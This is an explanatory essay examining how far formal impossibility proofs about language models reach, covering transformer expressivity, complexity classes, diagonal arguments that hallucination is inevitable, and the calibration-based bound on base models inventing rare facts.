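# How far formal impossibility results about language models reach

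## What an impossibility proof says, and about which machine

A language model is a computer program that continues text. An impossibility result about such programs is a proof that no system of a specified kind can meet a specified standard on a specified class of tasks. Researchers have published proofs that language models must hallucinate (produce plausible but false output), that they cannot compute certain functions, and that nobody can check them for safety. Sceptics cite these proofs as signs that the technology is near its limits, while people who fear AI cite some of them as signs that nobody can control it.

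A proof can be correct and still have little bearing on either claim. Its relevance depends on how it defines the kind of system, the standard and the class of tasks. "Language model" in a theorem may mean something much weaker or much stronger than the product people use under that name.

### One pass, many tokens, a whole system

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) starts from an informal definition of a model as a collection of conditional probabilities. For every string of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, including a special symbol that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. The probability of "Cats sleep" is the probability that a text opens with "Cats", times the probability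 of "sleep" after "Cats", times the probability of the end symbol after "Cats sleep". To generate text, software picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string.

This definition doesn't guarantee that the process stops. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, every later toss is heads. After tails, each further step is either another tails or the end, with equal probability. The sequence therefore goes on forever half of the time. This matters for proofs about what models compute, because computing a function normally means stopping with an answer.

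Essentially all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer first takes a weighted average of the numbers at that position and earlier ones (attention), then transforms the result independently of the other positions. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the number of layers as a constant, which it is once the model is built. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, therefore does many computations in parallel but only a fixed number of sequential steps, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

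Some impossibility proofs apply to a single forward pass. Others apply to a model that writes many tokens and rereads them before it answers. Still others apply to a whole system, in which ordinary software runs the model in a loop and connects it to memory, tools or other agents. Four additions turn the weakest of these machines into the strongest.

A language model can perform more sequential steps by writing more tokens, without any change to the network. Each token comes from a new pass that can use all the tokens before it, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence.

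External memory adds storage. A model that sees only a fixed window of text has a finite number of situations it can be in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000, that number is roughly a 1 followed by 1.28 million zeros. If the model always picks the likeliest token, it must eventually stop or return to a window it has seen before and repeat itself. A notebook or file store that can grow without limit removes this cap. (As the size of the number suggests, the cap is more of a problem for theorists than for users, who run into the length of the window long before they run into the count of its possible contents.)

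Tools add outside computation or outside information. Theorists model a tool as an oracle, a box that answers any question of a stated kind in one step. A code interpreter is itself a program, so the model and interpreter together are just a larger program, though one that may compute things the model alone could not. A search engine can also supply facts that are in neither the prompt nor the model's weights, such as last night's football score, which no amount of extra computation could recover.

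Working in parallel, ten agents can do in an hour what would take one agent up to ten hours. But a single agent with enough memory can simulate all ten in turn, so if the agents have no private information, it can compute anything the team can, though more slowly.

### A ladder of problems

A function is computable if some program stops with the right output for every input. Some functions are not computable, and the standard example is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. A diagonal argument, which constructs for each candidate program a case it fails on, shows that no program can do this. Loops, file stores, code interpreters and teams of agents are programs too, so combining them does not let a system compute such a function.

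Complexity theory sorts computable problems by the resources a machine needs as the input grows. The smaller classes describe circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another, as layers do in a transformer. "Polynomial" below means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube.

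| Class | What it allows | An everyday problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take majority votes | Deciding whether a yes/no ballot has passed |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length | Finding the ball after a long series of swaps among five cups |
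| L | Working memory that grows with the logarithm of the input length | Deciding whether any route joins two towns on a map of two-way roads |
| P | Polynomial time | Filling in the last cell of a spreadsheet of yes/no cells, each a formula on earlier cells |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Deciding whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Deciding whether a player can force a win at Reversi on a board of any size |

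Each class contains the one above it in the table. NP is the only one defined in terms of checking an answer. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, gives the example of a schedule or a route, which can be hard to find but is quick to check once proposed.

Kolaitis and Sengupta place a single forward pass inside TC0, provided the network's numbers have realistic precision. They also show that a model allowed to write polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, under an idealised form of attention. These results establish a difference in power only if TC0 and P are different classes, so it matters whether anyone has proved that they are.

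### What is proved and what is assumed

Little has been proved about which of these classes differ. AC0 is provably weaker than TC0, because circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size cannot take a majority vote. A theorem from the 1960s shows that machines with substantially more memory can solve more problems, which separates L from PSPACE. L is contained in P, P in NP, and NP in PSPACE, so at least one of these containments must be strict, but nobody has proved which. It was also unknown whether TC0 equals P when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026, so no proof had ruled out that a shallow circuit of majority gates could fill in the spreadsheet.

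That autumn, AI systems settled many old questions in the field, so a list of open problems from August needs checking. On the night of October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that they contained more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades, but nothing that brings P versus NP closer to a solution. One of the results concerns the ladder. It shows that coin flips add no power to a machine with logarithmic memory, so L and its randomised version are the same class. It doesn't separate L from any other class. Fortnow had an AI model compile a catalogue of the results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and none of the titles in it mentions a separation between two classes in the table.

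Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), an assumption dating from 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes/no variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). A month later, Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

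Researchers had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version disproved along with it, to derive limits on many other problems. Those limits no longer have that support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. Ten years earlier, Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) had defended relying on such assumptions on the grounds that nobody was likely to disprove them soon. Fortnow's examples included the strong exponential time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. The first has since been disproved and the second proved, so experts' confidence was wrong in one case and right in the other.

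In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proof shows that a circuit that can only add and multiply needs more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that looks almost the same as the determinant. Ordinary computers are not restricted to adding and multiplying, though, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) warns that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. The theorem therefore doesn't separate any of the ordinary complexity classes.

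The best known lower bounds for ordinary circuits are weaker. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication included a lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this bound grows as n times a power of log n, whereas every earlier bound of this kind was linear. Separating P from NP this way would require a bound that grows faster than every polynomial.

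P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, as were the questions of whether TC0 differs from NC1, NC1 from L, and L from P. Most researchers expect the classes to differ. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% before the November proofs, and would not guess whether a proof was a day or a year away. It is reasonable to assume that the classes differ, but a theorem that depends on this assumption should be labeled as conditional.

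### Five questions for any proof

Much of the confusion over impossibility results clears up once a reader puts these questions to the proof.

1. Which machine does it bound? A limit on one forward pass need not apply to a model that writes a thousand tokens first, and a limit on a closed program need not apply to a system that can look things up.

2. Does it concern some task or this task? Many proofs show that every system fails somewhere, without naming a task that anybody wants done. Rice's theorem, for example, rules out a general method for deciding what programs do. Yet Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that people did know how most well-designed programs worked. (It adds that neural networks are another matter, so the comfort here is limited.)

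3. Does it hold in the worst case or typically? A single failing input, however rare, is enough to break a worst-case standard. NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, have no known fast method that works on every input, but Fortnow observes in the same post that current tools often solve the practical instances well.

4. May the system abstain? A theorem about systems that must answer every question doesn't cover one that can reply "I don't know". The issue then becomes how often it has to. A system that always abstains is never wrong, and useless.

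5. Which unproved assumption does it use? Some proofs need none. Others need P ≠ NP, or TC0 ≠ NC1, or until October the exponential time hypothesis.

File compression is a useful test case because its impossibility proof is short and the technology is known to work. A lossless compressor, such as the one behind ZIP files, turns a file into another file from which a decompressor can recover the original exactly. No such compressor can shorten every file. There are eight three-bit files but only seven shorter files: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty file. If all eight shrank, at least two would become the same file, and the decompressor could not recover both originals. The same argument holds for any length n, because there are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones.

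The argument uses only counting, so no discovery about complexity classes can weaken it. It applies to every compressor, regardless of how much time or memory it has, and to a thousand compressors running in parallel. Outside information can help, though. If someone puts a film on a server and sends a friend the link, the friend can recover the whole film from a few dozen characters. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers decompressors that read only the short file, because the friend's decompressor also reads the server.

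The proof shows that every compressor fails on some file, but which file that is depends on the compressor. For any given file of two or more bits, somebody could build a compressor that reduces it to a single bit, though that compressor would make at least one other file longer.

The answer for typical cases depends on what counts as typical. If all files of a given length are equally likely, the limit is far worse than the theorem suggests. By the same kind of counting, fewer than one file in 500,000 can shrink by even 20 bits. But nearly all files of a given length are random noise, while the files people store are text, pictures and software, full of repetition that a compressor can exploit.

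Letting a compressor abstain removes most of the theorem's remaining practical effect. If compression has not shrunk a file, the compressor can keep the original and put one bit in front to mark it as uncompressed. The theorem still holds, but the only difference for the user is that an incompressible file of 8,000,000 bits becomes 8,000,001 bits long.

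## The proof that every computable model is wrong about something

The best-known proof that language models must hallucinate resembles the argument that no compressor can shrink every file. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) adapts it from learning theory, where similar results go back to the 1960s. The central theorems are sound and don't depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. They cover nearly every machine anyone could build, which makes them sound alarming but limits what they can explain.

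### What counts as a hallucination

Xu and colleagues define a language model as a total computable function, meaning a program that takes any string of text and always stops and outputs a string. The definition covers models of any size, architecture or training method. Real models are a small part of this class, so any limit that applies to every function in the class applies to them too.

Another function, f, defines correctness by assigning exactly one right output to every possible input. The model can train on any number of examples of the form (s, f(s)), and hᵢ denotes the model after i examples. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is at least one input s for which hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

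A model therefore avoids hallucination only if, at some stage of its training, it gives the correct output for every possible input string. Because f allows only one output per input, a true answer in different words counts as a hallucination, and so does "I don't know" unless f prescribes it, though few people would use the word for either.

### The diagonal table

Take three toy models and three prompts. Bold type marks the diagonal, and the last row gives the "correct" function f.

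| | Is 7 a prime number? | Is a shark a mammal? | Is Oslo in Norway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | no | **yes** |
| f | no | no | no |

We build f by reversing each answer on the diagonal. Model A answers yes to the question about 7, so f makes the right answer no. Models B and C answer yes to the questions about sharks and Oslo, so the right answers to those are also no. Every model therefore disagrees with f on at least one question.

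By any ordinary standard, model A got all three questions right. It counts as hallucinating only because the construction defines the right answer as something A does not give. Under f, 7 is not prime and Oslo is not in Norway, which the proof allows because it does not require f to describe the world.

The full proof does the same with an infinite table. The columns are all possible prompts, and the rows are all the models in some set, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training. Further training therefore only moves a model from one row that f contradicts to another. A program can compute f if it can generate the rows one after another. To find the right answer to prompt 500, it runs the model in row 500 on that prompt and returns a different answer.

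A set is computably enumerable if some program can list all its members. With that term, the three main theorems are:

- **Theorem 1.** For every computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable f such that every model in the set, at every stage of training, is wrong on at least one input.
- **Theorem 2.** For every such set, there is a computable f such that every model in it, at every stage, is wrong on infinitely many inputs.
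- **Theorem 3.** For every computable model, there is a computable f such that this model, at every stage, is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

To get infinitely many errors, f's answer to prompt number n must differ from the answers in all of the first n rows, not just row n. In the toy table, models A and B answer the shark question with "no" and "yes", so the right answer has to be some other string, such as "Thursday". Each model is then wrong on its own diagonal prompt and on every prompt after it.

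### The model comes first, the function second

All three theorems start with the models and then construct the function. Xu and colleagues note that the f in Theorem 3 differs from model to model. The order matters because every whole number has a larger one, for example, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Likewise, no computable f makes every model wrong, because a program that computes f is a model under the definition, and it is never wrong about f. In the toy example, a fourth model that answers no to everything gets all three prompts right.

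Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved a version that uses a single standard of correctness for all models instead of a different one for each. Every model is wrong about something under that standard, but no program can compute it.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, lose track of this difference. Their proof starts from a computable list of all computable models. No such list exists, and the diagonal argument itself is the reason: the f built from the list would be computable, so it would appear on the list and have to disagree with itself. They nevertheless conclude that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible". (Their argument for infinitely many errors has a smaller problem. On prompt k it contradicts model number k mod (k+1), which is always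 just model k, so it guarantees each model only one error.)

Xu and colleagues prove in an appendix that for any computably enumerable set of functions, there is a learner that gets whichever one is true exactly right after finitely many examples. The learner can try the candidates in order and adopt the first one that fits all the examples so far, since some example eventually rules out each wrong candidate. The functions computable in polynomial time form such a set. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't rule out a learner that can learn any of them, although trying programs one by one would be impractically slow.

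### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues call the set of all pairs (s, f(s)) a "formal world". They extend their result to actual chatbots in a single step, arguing that the formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination is inevitable in the real world too. They told Scientific American for its April 2024 article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn".

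The proof shows that for each computable model there is some formal world in which it fails. It doesn't show that this world is related to the questions people ask, and the one in the toy table is mostly unrelated to them.

Someone with a copy of the model could repair the step by writing a program that asks the model what the program itself will print, waits for the reply, and prints something else. The question "What will this program print?" then has a definite answer, and any prediction the model makes is false. So a model that must give a definite answer to every question does make real mistakes. But this works only because the program reacts to the model's answer. A person would also fail if a friend said "guess which hand I'll raise", waited for the guess, and raised the other hand. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, offer a version without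 code, in which they imagine asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate.

The proof also applies to a pocket calculator, which takes a string of key presses and returns a string of digits. If it answers 4 to 2 + 2, we can define f(2 + 2) as 5. A railway's timetable database is wrong in the same way if f has every train leaving a minute later than listed. Both hallucinate under the definition. Because the theorem covers calculators and chatbots equally, it can't explain why chatbots invent court cases while calculators don't get sums wrong.

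### The "guaranteed" failures

Xu and colleagues give a table of problems on which they consider hallucination guaranteed for models of various speeds. For models that run in polynomial time, which they take to include all existing ones, the table lists two well-known NP-complete problems. One is Boolean satisfiability, of which 3-SAT is a special case. The other is subset sum, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given number. Both entries assume P ≠ NP.

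NP-completeness guarantees less than the table suggests. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method is right on every instance, but one can still be right on every instance that comes up in practice. Finding which of 200 unpaid invoices add up to a payment of $8,143.50, for example, is a subset sum problem. A standard method works out every total that the first invoice can make, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. With amounts in cents, it needs about 163 million simple steps, which take a laptop about a second. The method becomes slow only when the amounts have far more digits than invoices do.

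Another entry is the task of listing all n-letter strings over a two-letter alphabet. Proving that this is infeasible for large n requires no unproved assumption, because the length of the answer grows exponentially with n. For n = 100 the list has about 10^30 entries, which is too many for any person or machine to write out, and a model that says so is not making a false statement.

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tried this task on five models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo. With the letters a and b, the best models managed strings of up to six letters, and all five failed at seven. Xu and colleagues took this as support for their claim, but a theorem about how running time grows with n doesn't forbid success at any particular n. The complete list for seven letters has only 128 strings, and they were surprised that the models failed on such short answers. Their prompt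 told the models not to respond with a script, although a few lines of code would have printed the list.

In another test, the models had to return the fifth character of a string. All five models failed once the string had 256 characters or more. No impossibility theorem applies to this task, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the models may not have reached their theoretical limits. The failures were ordinary weaknesses of models that are now long out of date.

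Another entry in the table, learning an arbitrary ranking, applies to all computable models. The model sees how some items rank and must then compare two new ones. The proof defines their order as the opposite of whatever the model guesses. The examples contain no information about the new pair, so the sensible reply is that one can't tell. In their experiment on rankings, Xu and colleagues accepted "unknown" as a correct answer about items missing from the examples, provided the model gave it consistently, but the definition in their theorem would count the same answer as a hallucination.

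### Silence, committees and outside knowledge

The paper's discussion of the theorem allows more abstention than its definition does. In that discussion, a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one, and a model that never answers never hallucinates. Once a model answers a question outside its training data, it will be wrong in *some* formal world, though again not necessarily ours. For example, a program that answers only sums it can check, and declines everything else, never states a falsehood.

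Combining models doesn't avoid the theorem, because a committee of models is still one program, with one row in the table. If models A, B and C vote, they answer yes, no and yes, and any f whose first answer is no contradicts them. Longer reasoning doesn't help either, because the construction uses only a model's final answer and defines f to differ from it. If a model changes its answer after checking its work, f is defined to differ from the new answer.

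The proof gives no reason to expect committees or longer reasoning to fail on ordinary questions. Extra computation can let a model get right many functions that it previously got wrong. Only the function in the theorem changes with the model, because the proof constructs a new one for each model.

Xu and colleagues call Theorem 3 "inapplicable" to systems that use tools such as databases, search engines and code interpreters, because these systems learn about f from sources other than training examples. This exemption seems too broad, since it includes tools that only compute. A model with a code interpreter is a bigger program with its own row, and therefore its own contradicting f. Outside information about f does break the construction, because the proof has to fix the system's answer before choosing f, and it can't do this if the system consults f before answering.

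### Is a document index an oracle?

Wang and colleagues turned that observation into a theorem about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. They model the collection as an oracle, an idealised device theorists use to represent tools, and describe the result as an "absolute escape" from hallucination.

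The proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle answers and then has the model copy the oracle. The model is therefore correct by definition, and we learn little about retrieval from the proof. A real index holds a finite number of documents, so an ordinary program can store it, and the model and index together are again one program with a row in the table. The index also lacks the answers to most possible questions, some of its documents may be wrong, and the search may return the wrong passage.

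An experiment in the same paper illustrates the gap. Wang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, an index of invented scientific facts that it couldn't have learned in training, such as that an element called Aurorium is a room-temperature superconductor. With retrieval, the model answered about 98.6% of 1,000 queries correctly, but it scored 76.5% on a test with 15% noise in the data. Retrieval worked well, but the errors are evidence against treating an index as an oracle.

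A search engine that people keep up to date comes closer, at least on the subjects it covers, because it keeps receiving new information from outside the system. How much this helps depends on the quality of the information, which computability theory can't determine.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Theorems 2 and 3 establish infinitely many errors, which sounds worse than Theorem 1's result, but they don't establish how often those errors occur. Suzuki and colleagues based their reply on this omission.

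They allow each prompt a set of acceptable outputs instead of a single right one, and assume that users' prompts follow some probability distribution. The hallucination probability is the chance that the model's output for a random prompt is unacceptable. They prove that a suitable learner can push this probability as close to zero as desired if it gets enough correct examples drawn from the same distribution. This holds whatever the truth is, even if no program can compute it.

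The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Their illustration uses whole numbers whose probability halves at each step. Say a user asks about 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. A model that is right up to 20 and wrong about every larger number makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that the user picks a number above 20 is 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

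The learner in their proof is a pure memoriser. It stores every example, returns the stored answer when a prompt recurs, and returns an empty string for any other prompt. Very long prompts are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the memoriser covers nearly everything users ask.

The weak point is the amount of data required, which grows exponentially with the length of the prompts to be covered. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no learner can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. If the truth can be anything, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another.

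They don't take this as a forecast for real models. Language has many regularities that a learner can exploit, and they assumed none of them so they could answer the diagonal argument under its own assumptions. That is fair, but the reply only refutes the inference from "infinitely many errors" to "frequent errors". It doesn't show that any feasible model has a low error rate, and it doesn't cover attackers, who pick the prompts most likely to make a model fail instead of drawing them at random. Estimating how often models err requires a different kind of argument, such as the statistical lower bound for calibrated base models.

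### Stronger claims and headlines

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) claim more than Xu and colleagues do. In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, they argue that every stage, from collecting training data to checking the output, has a non-zero probability of hallucination that no technique can remove.

In their argument about training data, Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that outputs the claim that there are true facts outside its training data. If the claim is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination, because it can't be verified from the training data. Calling a true statement a hallucination is an odd use of the word.

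The argument that models can't reliably retrieve a fact replaces retrieval with a different task, deciding whether an arbitrary program accepts one particular string and no other. That problem is undecidable, for reasons similar to those for the halting problem. Looking something up in a finite collection is much easier, since a program can read the whole collection and stop. Undecidability also doesn't imply any particular probability of error, because a program can fail on some instances of an undecidable problem and still be right on all the instances it ever receives.

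The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) makes a similar argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Some propositions are neither provable nor disprovable, it argues, so models will inevitably hallucinate about them. Suzuki and colleagues have a good answer. The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and a model can say so when asked about it.

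Other papers, such as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that Theorem 3 makes hallucination inevitable in practical applications because real models are computable. By contrast, *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) bases the claim on open-ended environments, where any learner, including a human, can generalise wrongly from past experience. That is a more plausible source of everyday errors, and it doesn't depend on a function designed to contradict the model.

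The press mostly repeated the conclusion without the definition. Less than a year after the Scientific American article, Nature ran a feature by Jones (2025) with the claim in its headline, *AI hallucinations can't be stopped*. In slides for a talk on the reply, Suzuki cites that feature and a Wikipedia article as discussions that presume hallucinations are inevitable.

The examples in these articles are different. Scientific American opened with a judge fining a New York law firm $5,000 over a brief containing more than six court cases invented by ChatGPT. Jones describes a chatbot that agreed when a user wrongly called helium the lightest element (it is hydrogen). Checking a register of cases or a periodic table would have caught these mistakes. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appeared to be accurate but was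 too broad to explain why specific errors happen. He pointed out that models hallucinate even on simple requests.

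## The proof that calibrated base models must make up rare facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a result about which mistakes a model will make and how often, which a diagonal argument doesn't show. The result covers a much narrower class of machines, namely base models, which have finished pretraining on text but haven't had the further training (post-training) that turns them into assistants. "Hallucination" here has its everyday sense again.

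One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. No general rule determines whether it is true. A phone keyboard that predicts what people will type should give such sentences a fair amount of probability, because people often write them. But if the same software generates text by sampling from those probabilities, nearly all the sentences of this kind that it produces will be false. Kalai and Vempala proved that the rate of such inventions must be close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

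Kalai and Vempala's 2024 proof left out prompts and the option to answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) added both and derived the result from a more general theorem about classification. Neither proof depends on an unproved assumption about complexity classes or on the design of the network.

### Writing is harder than marking

The general theorem compares generating text with judging whether it is valid. In the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, a classifier labels statements one at a time as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods, each equally likely to be picked.

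Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem then links the test result to the model's own writing:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier labels wrongly.
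- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements that the classifier accepts. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the share of training text that they make up.

The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. Each accepted falsehood appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often.

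Suppose that rejected statements make up 30% of the training text. All of that text is valid, so the classifier is wrong to reject it, and these statements make up 15% of the test. If δ is zero, rejected statements also make up 30% of the model's output. Valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors. Adding the accepted and rejected parts together gives the theorem.

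The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. Leaving aside leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

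### Why pretraining pushes δ towards zero

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. δ measures a weaker form of calibration, applied to text and at a single threshold.

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose the model gives accepted statements 30% of its probability, although they make up 40% of the training text. Slightly raising the probability of every accepted statement, and lowering the probabilities of all other text to keep the total at 1, would reduce the loss.

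Let a be the model's total probability for accepted statements and b their share of the training text. Multiplying the probabilities of accepted statements by s, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, changes the loss by log(1 + (s − 1)a) − b·log s. The slope of this expression at s = 1 is a − b, and δ is the absolute value of a − b. So as long as δ isn't zero, training can still reduce the loss through this kind of rescaling. Real training might stop short of the optimum, but a network flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with a small δ.

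A model can have a small δ without being any good, just as a forecaster who announces the annual average every day is calibrated. Calibration is therefore a mild condition, and it would be surprising if large base models failed it badly. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 point the same way. On multiple-choice questions the base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. (Kalai and Vempala note that this isn't quite the calibration in their theorem, which concerns generated text.)

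### Birthdays that appear once

To turn the theorem into a prediction, we need to know how much of what people write can't be predicted from the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples that give an answer found nowhere else in the data.

Suppose a training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two people from local obituaries once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the singleton rate (sr) is 0.20. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't include that person's birthday. The next birthday someone writes down is similar to the removed mention, so about 20% of the time it will be new to the model. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

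Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper makes this precise for arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose right answers are random and independent of each other. With N training examples, any learning method produces a model for which, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. The third is an allowance for chance, and it shrinks as the data grow. With sr at 0.20, the results are:

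| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | about 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | about 0.18 − δ |

The bound only becomes informative at roughly 330,000 examples, so the common summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, is an approximation for very large datasets. It is a good approximation because the theorem also shows that, at 100 million examples, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%. This model memorises every birthday it has seen. For the others, it answers "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training text, and otherwise picks a date at random.

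That construction also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model says it as often as people do in that text, but the facts people don't know aren't the same as the facts missing from the model's data.

Unlike the diagonal argument, this theorem identifies a type of question that people do ask and gives an average error rate for it. Larger networks and longer training on the same data don't help, because the data doesn't contain the missing dates. The theorem is uninformative about facts that appear often. Country capitals, for example, have a singleton rate of about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

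The proof also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala expected these references to have a low singleton rate, since authors and publishers list them in many places. The proof probably doesn't explain the made-up court cases in the New York brief either, as courts and lawyers tend to cite published rulings repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity could be the cause of the invented references, and that looking titles up in a database would help even if the database contained only titles from the training data.

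Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near 0% and rose roughly linearly with the share of monofacts, Kalai and Vempala's word for facts that appear once in the training data. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases and had the largest effect where monofacts were common. Both results fit the theorem, but a corpus of about 5,000 examples is tiny, and nobody has counted the monofacts in a commercial model's training data and compared them with the model's errors.

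### How a model escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

The inequality holds for every model, including this system, but δ is now large. Suppose people who write about a certain birthday always give the date, while an assistant that hasn't seen the date always says "I don't know". The assistant puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero.

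Losing calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent errors. A model that answers "15 June" for every unknown birthday also has a δ close to 1, so the bound no longer applies to it, but it is almost always wrong. Post-training has to move probability from guesses to abstentions.

To stop hallucinating, an assistant must give up its resemblance to the training text, but it can still abstain exactly when its chance of being right falls below some threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. "Calibrated" is therefore an unfortunate word in this proof, because it suggests that a model must lose the ability to estimate its own reliability to stop hallucinating. In a talk on the paper, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

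### Exams that reward guessing

In practice, post-trained assistants still guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

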